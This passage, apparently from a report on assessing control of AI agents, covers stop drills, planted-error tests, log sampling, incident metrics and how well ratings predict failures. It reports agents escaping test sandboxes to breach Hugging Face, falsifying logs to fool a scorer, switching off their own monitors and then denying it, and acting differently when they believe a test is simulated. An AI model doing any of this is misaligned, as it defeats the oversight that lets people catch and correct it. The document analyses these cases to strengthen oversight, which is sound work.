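A stop drill should measure the time from the instruction to stop until the agent's last action. The clock should keep running after someone presses the button, because the hypothetical distributor's purchasing agent might have ten queued orders that still go out. The assessor should therefore take the finishing time from the ordering system rather than the agent's status page.

In a sound drill, someone outside the team chooses the agent and the time, which may be at night or on a weekend, and doesn't warn the person on call. The agent should be in the middle of real work. The company should set a time limit beforehand, perhaps 15 minutes for an agent that can spend money, and count every drill it starts, even those it abandons.

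A company that wants a good result can hold the drill on a weekday morning with its best engineer, stop an agent that was idle, or relabel a slow stop as a practice run. It can also stop one agent and ignore any others it has passed work to.

### What do 60 successful drills prove?

Suppose the hypothetical distributor fixes the problems that made its Saturday drill take 3 hours and 40 minutes, then runs 60 more drills, and its agents stop within 15 minutes in all of them. The best single estimate of the failure rate is zero, but a system that sometimes fails can produce 60 successes in a row.

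If each drill has a probability *p* of failing, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails 3% of the time would still pass 60 drills in a row about 16% of the time, and one that fails 5% of the time would pass them all about 4.6% of the time.

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which 60 drills would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives a *p* of 4.87%, so the true failure rate may be nearly 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the distributor needs 299 drills without a failure, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05.

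| Drills in a row without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

If no drill has failed, dividing 3 by the number of drills gives a quick estimate of the bound. A single failure makes the target much harder to reach. One failure in 60 drills raises the bound to about 7.7%, and the distributor would then need 473 drills in total, with no further failures, to get below 1%.

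At one drill a week, 299 drills would take almost six years, and the developer would probably replace the model several times before then. The distributor may do better to add a second way of stopping the purchasing agent, such as having its bank block payments. If each method failed 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both would fail together 0.25% of the time.

#### When the calculation doesn't apply

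The calculation assumes that the drills are independent. If the distributor runs all 60 in one afternoon with the same engineer and the same login service, they are closer to one drill than to 60, because one fault could make them all fail. Stopping 60 agents with a single command also counts as one drill.

The success rate in drills is also an average over whatever the company tested. Suppose one of the hypothetical distributor's 230 agents can never be stopped. If the distributor picks an agent at random for each of 299 drills, it has about a 27% chance of never picking that one. It should test its most dangerous agents separately.

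Drills must also take place under conditions similar to those of a real emergency. After 299 successful drills on quiet weekdays, the distributor would still know little about how well it would respond to an emergency on a Saturday or during its busiest weeks.

Finally, the system has to behave the same way in a test as in real use. A payroll program usually does, but an AI agent may notice signs of a test and act differently. Anthropic met this problem when it simulated an incident in which one of its models had attacked real systems. The model from the real incident took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about predicting what they would do in the real world.

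In stop drills, the distributor can reduce this problem by using the exact command it would use in an emergency and not mentioning a drill in the agent's instructions.

### Planted errors

The approver at the hypothetical distributor caught 12 of 20 planted faulty orders, or 60%, but that rate depends heavily on which errors the tester planted. Suppose the approver caught all eight orders with an obvious error (an extra zero or a nonexistent supplier) but only four of the twelve that duplicated earlier orders. If the tester had planted 16 obvious errors and four duplicates, the same approver would probably have caught about 17 of the 20, or 85%.

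The tester should therefore plant orders containing the kinds of error the agent has actually made, in roughly the same proportions, and report the catch rate for each kind. The approver should meet the planted orders in the normal queue, and a second person must make sure none reaches a supplier. The tester should also count the good orders the approver rejects, because an approver who rejected everything would catch every error.

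Planting 20 orders in one month may also give a misleading result, because an approver who spots one strange order may concentrate harder for the rest of the week. If the distributor planted 20 every month for a year and the approver caught 144 of the 240, the range for the true rate would narrow to roughly 54% to 66%. It is fair to tell the approver that any order might be planted, and doing so may make them more careful, but telling them which month to expect it would spoil the test.

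### Samples of action logs

An assessor can take a random sample of an agent's actions and work out what share the agent had permission to take at the time. It's best to draw the sample from a record that the agent doesn't control. At the hypothetical distributor, the assessor could pick 100 supplier invoices at random, find each order in the purchasing agent's log, and check it against the agent's permissions when it placed the order. A sample drawn from the log would miss any order the agent never logged.

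Outside investigators used a similar check after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts OpenAI had given them for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in those transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

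They also found that agents had falsified log entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they noticed were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, but a human auditor would have read the same false entries.

Checking actions one at a time can also miss violations spread across several actions. If the hypothetical purchasing agent splits a large order into small ones, a sample of single orders would still show perfect compliance. The assessor also has to add up orders by supplier and day.

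A random sample usually finds common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If 10 of the distributor's 50,000 agent actions in a month are unauthorised, a sample of 300 has only about a 6% chance of including any of them. To find rare violations, the distributor needs software that checks every action, which the assessor can then test.

A company can also unintentionally leave its worst systems out of the sample. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons didn't run on some contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters were part of the company's published safeguards, and anyone who checked only customers' chats could have found them working every time.

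### Recovery exercises

A recovery exercise measures how long the company takes to return to a known good state, how much of the damage it can reverse, and what the remaining damage would cost. The hypothetical distributor could pretend that 40 of last month's orders were wrong. Its buyers might identify all 40 within two hours, but find that suppliers' terms let them cancel only 28. At $4,000 each, the other 12 would cost the distributor up to $48,000.

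Someone other than the usual administrator should restore the backup on a separate system and compare the result with something independent, such as a stock count. The buyers should ring a few suppliers to ask whether they would agree to cancel, instead of assuming they would.

An organisation can most easily make the result look better by measuring only what computers can undo. The distributor could truthfully report that it had restored 100% of its records, even though the 12 contracts remained binding. It could also choose a recent, complete backup for the test, whereas in a real incident a fault might have been corrupting the records for weeks.

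### How control failed at two AI laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic both had published safety frameworks in 2026, but AI agents at both companies acted outside their authorised scope. The companies' accounts of these incidents are unusually detailed, so an assessor can see which procedures failed and how a test might have exposed the weakness earlier.

#### OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment was meant to be isolated from the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Agents got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

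Staff had already seen parts of the problem, starting with the unauthorised traffic in May. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to agents that were passing messages through an internal service and using that service to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

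On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But the incident response leaders didn't realise how significant the agents' messages were. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service.

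The monitoring tools worked on 27 June and 5 July, and people had the power to stop the tests. The failure was in deciding what to do with the alerts. A drill that begins with an instruction to stop an agent wouldn't reveal this weakness. The hypothetical distributor could begin some drills with an ambiguous alert, such as 40 orders to a new supplier in an hour, and see whether the person on call stops the agent, asks for help or ignores the alert. A recovery exercise should likewise include the decision to restart.

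Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look further, and on 20 July, nine days after the breach began, it found evidence linking its agents to the attack. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after.

Containment took longer. OpenAI began shutting down the tests and the agents' access on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version from the same family still running.

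OpenAI investigated the attack with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research separately investigated the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

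The outside team's agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The list of missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. It is believable because it embarrasses the company, but the outside team didn't check whether it was complete.

The investigation's findings also depended on who selected the evidence. On their first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted the gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196, and they substantially revised their report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

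OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Teams paged about a severe alert then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas the test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

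OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the July breach. This is encouraging, but the company tested the monitoring on an incident it had already studied in detail. Staff had also received alerts before the breach, so better monitoring would have helped only if they had acted on its alerts.

Assessors also need to check that monitoring is running. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an OpenAI agent switched off alerts meant for the security team while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not done so. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. Assessors should therefore ask what share of agents' activity the monitors cover,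 without relying on the agents' own answers. They could also arrange for someone to switch a monitor off and see how long it takes anyone to notice.

#### Anthropic

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but the partner's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

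Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. He saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's systems would ever have caught the incidents by themselves. That is hard to prove, but OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted the review.

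The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed an incident because it left out some of the relevant tests. Examining the same transcripts more carefully wouldn't have helped. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found more tests that had had internet access, including a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other cases as serious.

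Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it, and that it shouldn't have relied only on Claude's statements. Assessors should check whether a company has revised its first account of an incident.

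When Anthropic replayed the incidents through its monitoring systems, the new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. New monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the worst case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A company that relies on one AI system to check another should therefore test whether the other system's reasoning can mislead the checker.

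Anthropic now uses a system that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has asked partners to confirm before every test that the environment is isolated, and before each set of runs that the task can be solved, because agents given impossible tasks are more likely to look for a way around the rules. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

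In separate work on its training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake when they let the test continue on 27 June. Assessors can check for this by having someone independent reassess a sample of the alerts that staff have closed.

### Why incident counts mislead

A company that improves its detection will usually report more incidents. Suppose the hypothetical distributor's agents make 40 serious errors in one year and staff notice 35% of them, so the log shows 14. The next year the agents make 30, a quarter fewer, but staff notice 80% of them, so the log grows by 71% to 24.

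OpenAI's published incidents are hard to interpret. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) reports that the company's incident page listed 19 cases. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI identified or published them months later. In one week it published four cases from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September.

Charting the 19 cases by publication date would make the autumn look worst, but charting them by when they happened would show a peak in May and June. Neither chart would show that control had improved since June, because OpenAI may not have found the later cases yet. In September the company was still conducting an "extensive and ongoing review" of its agents' internet use, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026).

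A company that doesn't look for incidents, or doesn't publish them, appears to have none. Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised environment. Anthropic replied but didn't address the question. The number could be zero or several hundred, and an outsider counting public disclosures would get the same total either way.

Wider collections have the same limitation as Kenneally's set of public incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These cases show that the problem affects more than one company. They can't show which developer has the best control, because the developers that search and publish most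 will contribute the most cases.

Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* describes voluntary guidance that three US agencies published on 16 October. The guidance defines a control incident as a significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A laboratory that also counted attempts its controls blocked would report more incidents than one that followed this wording closely, even if it had better control over its AI.

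Planted errors can help estimate how many real errors a check missed. Suppose the hypothetical distributor's approver rejected 30 orders with real faults last year. If the approver caught 12 of 20 planted faulty orders, or 60%, there were probably about 50 real ones, of which 20 got through. Because the test was so small, the number that got through could be anywhere from about 7 to 53. The estimate also fails if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, but it is better than assuming that the approver caught everything.

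### Measures that are harder to misread

An assessor can learn more from how a company handled its incidents than from how many it recorded. Time to detect runs from the start of the harmful activity until someone recognises it. Time to contain runs from that recognition until the activity stops, and time to disclose from the same point until the company has told the people affected. An assessor should also ask how many incidents the company found before an outsider did, and how many had a cause it had seen before. The table applies these measures to the two laboratories.

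| Measure | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 9 days from the start of the breach until OpenAI found its link to it | About 3 months for the earliest of the first three, and about 7 for the fourth |
| Time to contain | First steps the same day; the last known version of the research model shut down 9 days later | Not meaningful, because the tests had ended before anyone noticed |
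| Time to disclose | The same day to Hugging Face, the next day to the public | A week from the start of the search to publication, for the first three |
| Found internally | No; Hugging Face announced the breach first | Yes, but after OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a search |
| Repeats of a cause | Agents got back onto the internet a day after the tests resumed | The same partner's tests in all four cases |

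A company can still improve these figures by choosing when to start counting. OpenAI's detection time is nine days if counted from the start of the breach, but 23 days if counted from the alert on 27 June. The assessor should choose the starting point and ask for the evidence behind it. Legal deadlines have the same problem. A developer could take three months to notice an incident and still meet the RAISE Act's 72-hour limit, because the 72 hours start only after it notices.

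Disclosure times also vary within one company, so an assessor should ask for the slowest time as well as the typical one. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of finding the link. But Australian officials did not learn of a June breach of a Medicare data portal until almost three months after it happened, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). OpenAI admitted it should have notified them sooner once it knew.

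A thorough search can make detection times look worse for a while. When Anthropic widened its search and found the incident from January, its longest detection time rose from about three months to about seven. A company that had not widened its search would still have reported about three months. Assessors should therefore read detection times alongside a description of what the company searched.

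Staff at the hypothetical distributor were the first to notice nine of its 14 incidents (64%). That share would rise if customers found it harder to complain, so the assessor should also look at returned goods and disputed invoices.

Repeated incidents are probably the best evidence of whether a company learns from its failures, but what counts as a repeat depends on how broadly the company defines a cause. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal service that OpenAI provided for something else, using one flaw before 5 July and a different one afterwards. The later use counts as a repeat only if the definition is broad enough to cover both flaws. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, which would make it harder for a company to choose a narrow definition when that is convenient.

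The same choice would arise at the hypothetical distributor if its purchasing agent split a large order in March and its delivery agent split a large freight booking in June. The two agents have different owners, who might each record a new problem and fix it. An assessor should count the June split as a repeat, because after March nobody checked whether other agents could avoid approval in the same way.

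## Do better ratings predict fewer failures?

A rating has predictive validity if companies that score well go on to have fewer or smaller failures. An insurer setting next year's premium and an investor comparing two companies both need such a rating. A rating can be repeatable, detailed and honestly produced but still fail to predict failures.

### What a fair test requires

To test whether ratings predict failures, assessors have to rate the companies before the failures happen. If an assessor rates the hypothetical distributor after a bad year, knowing about that year will probably affect the score. The distributor may also have added controls because of its failures, which would make good controls appear to predict failures.

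The companies must also record failures in the same way. Companies that detect failures better will log more of them, so a rating that gave points for good monitoring could appear to predict more failures.

The comparison has to account for how much AI each company uses and for what purpose. Suppose the distributor has 23 incidents in a year with 230 agents, and a rival has 10 with 50 agents. The distributor has more than twice as many incidents but half as many per agent. Even the rate per agent could be misleading if the distributor's agents spend money and the rival's only draft emails.

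The hardest problem is that careful companies are more likely to ask for a rating. Rated companies may therefore have fewer failures than others even if the rating process changed nothing (a selection effect). An insurer can still use such a rating, because it identifies customers with lower risk. But a board considering paying for a certificate needs to know whether getting it would reduce the company's own failures. If a regulator made the certificate compulsory, careless companies would get it too, and it would stop identifying the careful ones.

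### IBM's figures on AI agents

In June 2026, IBM reported that organisations that build control into their AI systems have 25% fewer incidents, and that they run 16 times as many agents as organisations relying on manual governance. The figures come from its survey of 2,000 technology executives in 33 countries and territories.

IBM counted an incident when an agent did something unintended or harmful that a human had to correct. The organisations averaged 54 incidents in the past year, and 17% were severe, meaning they took more than four hours to contain.

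The press release doesn't specify whether the 25% reduction is in incidents per organisation or per agent, which makes a large difference. Suppose a company with manual governance has 100 agents and 40 incidents a year, and a company with built-in control has 1,600 agents. If the reduction is per organisation, the second company has 30 incidents a year, and its rate per agent is about 95% lower. If it is per agent, the second company has 480.

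The full report, IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), doesn't settle this, because its text gives the 16-fold figure but not the 25%. Its other figures are also hard to reconstruct. IBM expects the average number of agents to grow by 38% by 2027, but the report gives growth of 60% or more for every region. Both can be right only if IBM calculated them differently.

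IBM scored each organisation's governance on seven features: ownership, access controls, activity monitoring, ways to override an agent, risk assessment before launch, rollback procedures and a formal framework. The executives described these features in the same survey in which they reported the past year's incidents, so the scores don't predate the incidents. An executive who is proud of the company's controls may also remember fewer incidents.

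The definition of an incident may favour built-in control too. If the hypothetical distributor's software automatically cancelled 10 of the purchasing agent's 40 wrong orders, no human would have to correct those 10, and the count would fall by 25%. The distributor would avoid some harm, but its agent would make as many mistakes as before. Better monitoring would raise the count, and nobody can tell from the published figures which effect was stronger.

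IBM identified the leading organisations by combining the governance score with measures of how easily they could move work between cloud providers and how well they managed AI spending. If the 25% describes that group, it may partly reflect good management in general. The IBM Institute for Business Value warns against treating the associations in its report as proof of direct causation. IBM also sells the kind of control for which it reported good results.

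The survey is therefore weak evidence that built-in control reduces failures, although the idea is plausible. Nobody followed the organisations after scoring them, so the survey didn't test whether the scores predict later failures.

Certificates and scores for AI have had little time to build a record. AIUC launched only in 2025, and the AgentStripes paper warns against using it to predict incidents. An insurer or certifier that claims its rating predicts losses should be able to produce a study that tracked companies' losses after they were rated.

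### Cyber controls and insurance claims

Cyber insurance researchers have much more data. Scott Stransky, who heads cyber risk research at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, has presented comparisons covering about 17,900 organisations.

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the researchers divided the probability of a claim or reported event at companies without it by the probability at companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have a claim or reported event.

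| Control | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on all systems (hardening) | 5.58 |
| Managing administrator rights on individual computers | 2.92 |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 |
| Fixing high-severity weaknesses within seven days | 2.19 |
| Fixing critical weaknesses within seven days | 1.57 |
| Multi-factor authentication for remote logins | 1.25 |
| Multi-factor authentication for administrators | 0.85 |
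| Multi-factor authentication for the most sensitive data and systems | 0.84 |
| All three uses of multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

The ratio for hardening is less certain than it looks, because 96% of companies had the control. Among 1,000 companies, only 40 would lack it. If six of those 40 had a claim, one more or one fewer would change the ratio by about a sixth.

Some of the ratios probably reflect what kind of company adopts a control. Critical weaknesses are more dangerous than high-severity ones, so fixing them quickly ought to help more, but fixing critical weaknesses quickly had the lower ratio. About half the companies aimed to fix critical weaknesses within a week, and only about a quarter aimed to do so for high-severity ones. The companies in that quarter may be more careful about everything.

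Marsh McLennan looked at each control separately and warned readers not to multiply the ratios, because companies with one control tend to have others. Multiplying the three highest ratios would suggest that a company with all three controls was 36 times less likely to have a claim, which is hard to believe.

The two ratios below 1 are also a reason to interpret the results cautiously. Companies that required multi-factor authentication for administrators were slightly more likely to have an event than companies that didn't. The control is unlikely to cause attacks. Bigger companies may both use it more and attract more attackers, and the ratios don't separate the effect of company size from the effect of the control.

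A later Marsh study, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), reported much smaller differences. Companies that regularly practise responding to a breach were 13% less likely to have a significant cyber event, which means the others were about 1.15 times as likely to have one. For each additional 25 percentage points of a company's computers that had software to detect and respond to attacks, its chance of a breach was 10% lower. Among companies with multi-factor authentication, those whose version resists phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach.

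Companies practise their response to limit the damage after an attacker gets in, so it's surprising that these exercises are associated with fewer breaches. Marsh suggests that planning encourages better habits and stronger controls elsewhere. Companies that find time for exercises may also have been more careful already. Similarly, the hypothetical distributor's stop drills could be a useful sign to an insurer that the company is careful, even though they don't make the purchasing agent less likely to place a wrong order.

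The differences may have shrunk partly because weak companies have caught up. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that companies used to differ in whether they had the basic controls, and now differ mainly in how well they use them. If that is right, a yes-or-no questionnaire loses predictive value as more companies answer yes.

Both Marsh studies also rely on companies' own answers, which can be wrong, as Travelers alleged about ICS. Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* used security data from the ratings company Bitsight instead. It compared thousands of organisations that had incidents with others that hadn't, and found a statistically significant correlation between Bitsight's measures and incidents. In a sample that large, a correlation can be significant but too weak to help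 much with a decision about a single organisation. Bitsight sells the ratings and Marsh McLennan is a broker, so a study by an insurer with its own money at risk would be more convincing.

### Injuries before and after certification

OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a standard for managing health and safety at work. It is a useful comparison for ISO/IEC 42001, which also certifies procedures rather than results.

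The strongest study discussed here, *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It included roughly 300 certified sites, according to BSI, a certification body.

Viswanathan and her co-authors found that sites that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable sites. They estimated that certification then reduced the total number of cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

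To separate the two, they matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time. These invented figures show how this works.

| Hypothetical injuries per 1,000 workers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All uncertified sites | 60 | 54 |
| Uncertified sites that resemble the certified ones | 50 | 45 |
| Certified sites | 50 | 36 |

After certification, certified sites have 33% fewer injuries than uncertified sites in general (36 against 54). But the certified sites were already safer, and injuries at similar sites without a certificate fell from 50 to 45. Certification therefore accounts for only the difference between 45 and 36, which is 20%. An insurer could reasonably use the 33% to set a price, but a board considering certification should expect a reduction closer to 20%.

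Researchers using this method can still mistake one cause for another. A new manager who cares about safety might both apply for the certificate and replace the dangerous machinery, and the researchers would then credit the certificate with the effect of the new machinery.

The injury records are also incomplete. David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety regulator, cited an official estimate that the bureau's survey captures only 40% to 70% of injuries. The true effect is larger than 20% if certification leads staff to record injuries more carefully, and smaller if it makes them reluctant to report injuries that would spoil a good record.

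#### A less encouraging result from Spain

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) examined a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, of which 1,898 were certified to OHSAS 18001. Certified firms averaged 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 at the others. But certification alone explained 0.1% or less of the variation in accident rates between firms. Adding sector and size raised this only to 4.8% for minor accidents.

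Certified firms also had a higher rate of fatal accidents, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees compared with 0.05 for uncertified firms. These figures are averages of each firm's own rate, so a single death at a certified firm with ten employees would raise the certified average by about 0.05, as much as the entire uncertified average. A few deaths at small firms could therefore account for most of the gap, which does not show that certification causes deaths.

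Selection seems to have worked differently in Spain. Across 51 kinds of business, certification was more common where minor and serious accidents were more frequent. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in dangerous industries want to look responsible, and that many adopt the standard for that reason without changing how they work.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the American finding. Certification may be more common in dangerous industries, and also among the safer firms within each industry. In construction, for example, certified Spanish firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, while uncertified firms had 186. But the certified firms were also bigger, and bigger firms tended to have fewer minor accidents anyway.

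The Spanish survey couldn't show whether certification reduced accidents or safer firms were more likely to get certified, because it collected data on certification and the previous two years' accidents at the same time. IBM's survey has the same weakness.

#### Other evidence on certificates and inspections

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, followed 211 listed US manufacturers from two years before certification to two years after. Before they started, these firms had 0.089 safety violations per 10,000 employees, about a seventh of their industries' rate of 0.641. Even so, their safety record had improved relative to similar firms by the year they were certified. The gains were larger at firms that employed more people or spent more on research relative to their assets, which the researchers used as signs of complex operations.

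Violations are a doubtful substitute for injuries, because they are recorded only when an inspector visits. If inspectors visited certified firms less often, those firms would appear to improve. Lo and colleagues also chose comparison firms with similar profitability rather than similar safety, because they lacked the resources to collect safety data on every listed firm.

There is less evidence on the newer standard, ISO 45001. *Enhancing OSH Performance* used published data on 100 organisations and found lower injury rates and fewer deaths at those certified to it. Certification may have improved safety, or safer organisations may have been more likely to seek it.

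A study can also go wrong by following only the companies that survive. *How the ISO 9001 Standard for Quality Management Systems Affects Employees* (Levine and Toffel, 2008) reports that companies that adopted a quality standard were much less likely to go out of business than similar companies that didn't. If an AI failure bankrupted a poorly rated company and researchers dropped it from their data, poorly rated companies would look safer than they are.

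Researchers can avoid selection bias if companies are chosen for assessment at random. California's safety regulator chooses some workplaces for inspection this way. According to ISHN's *Study* (2012), researchers analysed these inspections as they would a clinical trial and concluded that inspections make workplaces safer without reducing employment. Earlier studies without random selection had produced conflicting results. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* lists some that found little or no link between inspections and injuries, and others that found a decline in injuries.

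An AI insurer could copy the California design by offering free tests of AI agents to half its customers, chosen at random, and comparing the two halves' losses a year later. This would show whether testing reduces losses. To find out whether test scores predict losses, the insurer would compare the losses of high and low scorers among the customers it tested.

### What could carry over to AI

Evidence from cyber insurance suggests that using a control throughout a company matters more than having it in some parts. This probably applies to AI agents too. If the hypothetical distributor requires approval for its purchasing agent but not its delivery agent, it has a large gap that a yes-or-no question about approval would not reveal.

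The benefits of a management system might also extend to AI, because assigning owners, looking for hazards and correcting mistakes are useful with any technology. The result for complex manufacturers is mildly encouraging, since a company with 230 agents is also a complex operation. But companies could just as easily repeat what happened in Spain, adopting ISO/IEC 42001 to reassure customers without changing how their agents operate.

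The sizes of the effects are much less likely to transfer to AI. The dangers of a saw or a toxic solvent change slowly, so a procedure that worked in 2000 may still work in 2016. Cybersecurity changes faster. By the time Marsh McLennan published its 2023 study, newer products had overtaken some of the security software that companies were using when the claims arose. AI changes faster still. Executives in IBM's survey put the average useful life of an AI model at about 14 months, and a control that suits one model may be inadequate for the next. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore no basis for taking, say, 20% off the hypothetical distributor's expected annual loss of $160,000.

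### How many companies would a study need?

Suppose well-rated companies have a 1% chance of a serious AI loss each year and poorly rated companies have a 2% chance. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two yearly loss rates, they need approximately this many company-years in each group:

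*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 2% and 1%, *n* is about 2,300. A company-year is one company observed for one year, so the study could follow 2,300 companies in each group for a year, or 230 in each group for ten years. On average, the poorly rated group would have about 46 losses and the other group about 23.

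A rating would be unusually good if the companies it rated higher had half the risk of failure of the others. If the difference were 20%, as in the American study of injuries, researchers would need about 17,300 company-years in each group to detect it.

| Hypothetical comparison | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Serious loss: 2% or 1.6% a year | About 17,300 company-years |
| Serious loss: 2% or 1% a year | About 2,300 company-years |
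| Any insured loss: 20% or 10% a year | About 200 company-years |
| Incidents: an average of 54 or 40.5 a year | About 200 company-years |

The last row uses IBM's average of 54 incidents, a 25% reduction, and an assumed standard deviation as large as the average, which means that companies differ widely.

An insurer with 1,000 customers, half of them well rated, would collect 500 company-years of data on each group every year. It would need more than four and a half years to distinguish a 2% annual failure rate from a 1% rate. If customers kept each AI model for 14 months, they would replace their models about four times in that period.

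The insurer could rate each company again whenever that company changed its model, and combine the results. This keeps the ratings current, but it assumes a given score means the same thing for every generation of models. A score that predicted failures when agents drafted emails might not predict them once agents could move money. To finish within one 14-month generation instead, the insurer would need about 2,000 companies in each group from the start.

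The calculation also assumes that losses are independent. If most of the well-rated companies used one developer's model and the rest used another's, a single faulty update could determine which group had more losses. Where possible, researchers should compare companies that use the same model.

### Outcomes that happen more often

A study needs far fewer companies if it counts something more common than serious losses. Marsh McLennan did this by including events that companies reported to their insurers but that led to no insured loss. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for regulators to use them to compare plants, so regulators also track more frequent events such as unplanned reactor shutdowns.

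For AI agents, severe incidents as IBM defines them look like a good outcome to test ratings against. If 17% of the average organisation's 54 incidents a year take more than four hours to contain, it has about nine such incidents a year, and each is more likely to cause a substantial financial loss than one fixed in five minutes. Other candidates are unauthorised actions that an agent completed, wrong payments that the company had to recover, and errors that customers found before the company did.

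Researchers would have to define these outcomes themselves and check the records, because otherwise companies with poor monitoring would again appear to do best. At the hypothetical distributor, researchers would find unauthorised purchases in the supplier invoices even if no one at the company had noticed them.

Planted errors avoid differences in how companies record failures, since every company can receive the same ones. But they can't be used for both the rating and the outcome it is supposed to predict. If the distributor's score depends on how many planted orders its approver catches, the score will predict how many the approver catches next month. That would show that the approver is consistent, but not that the company loses less money.

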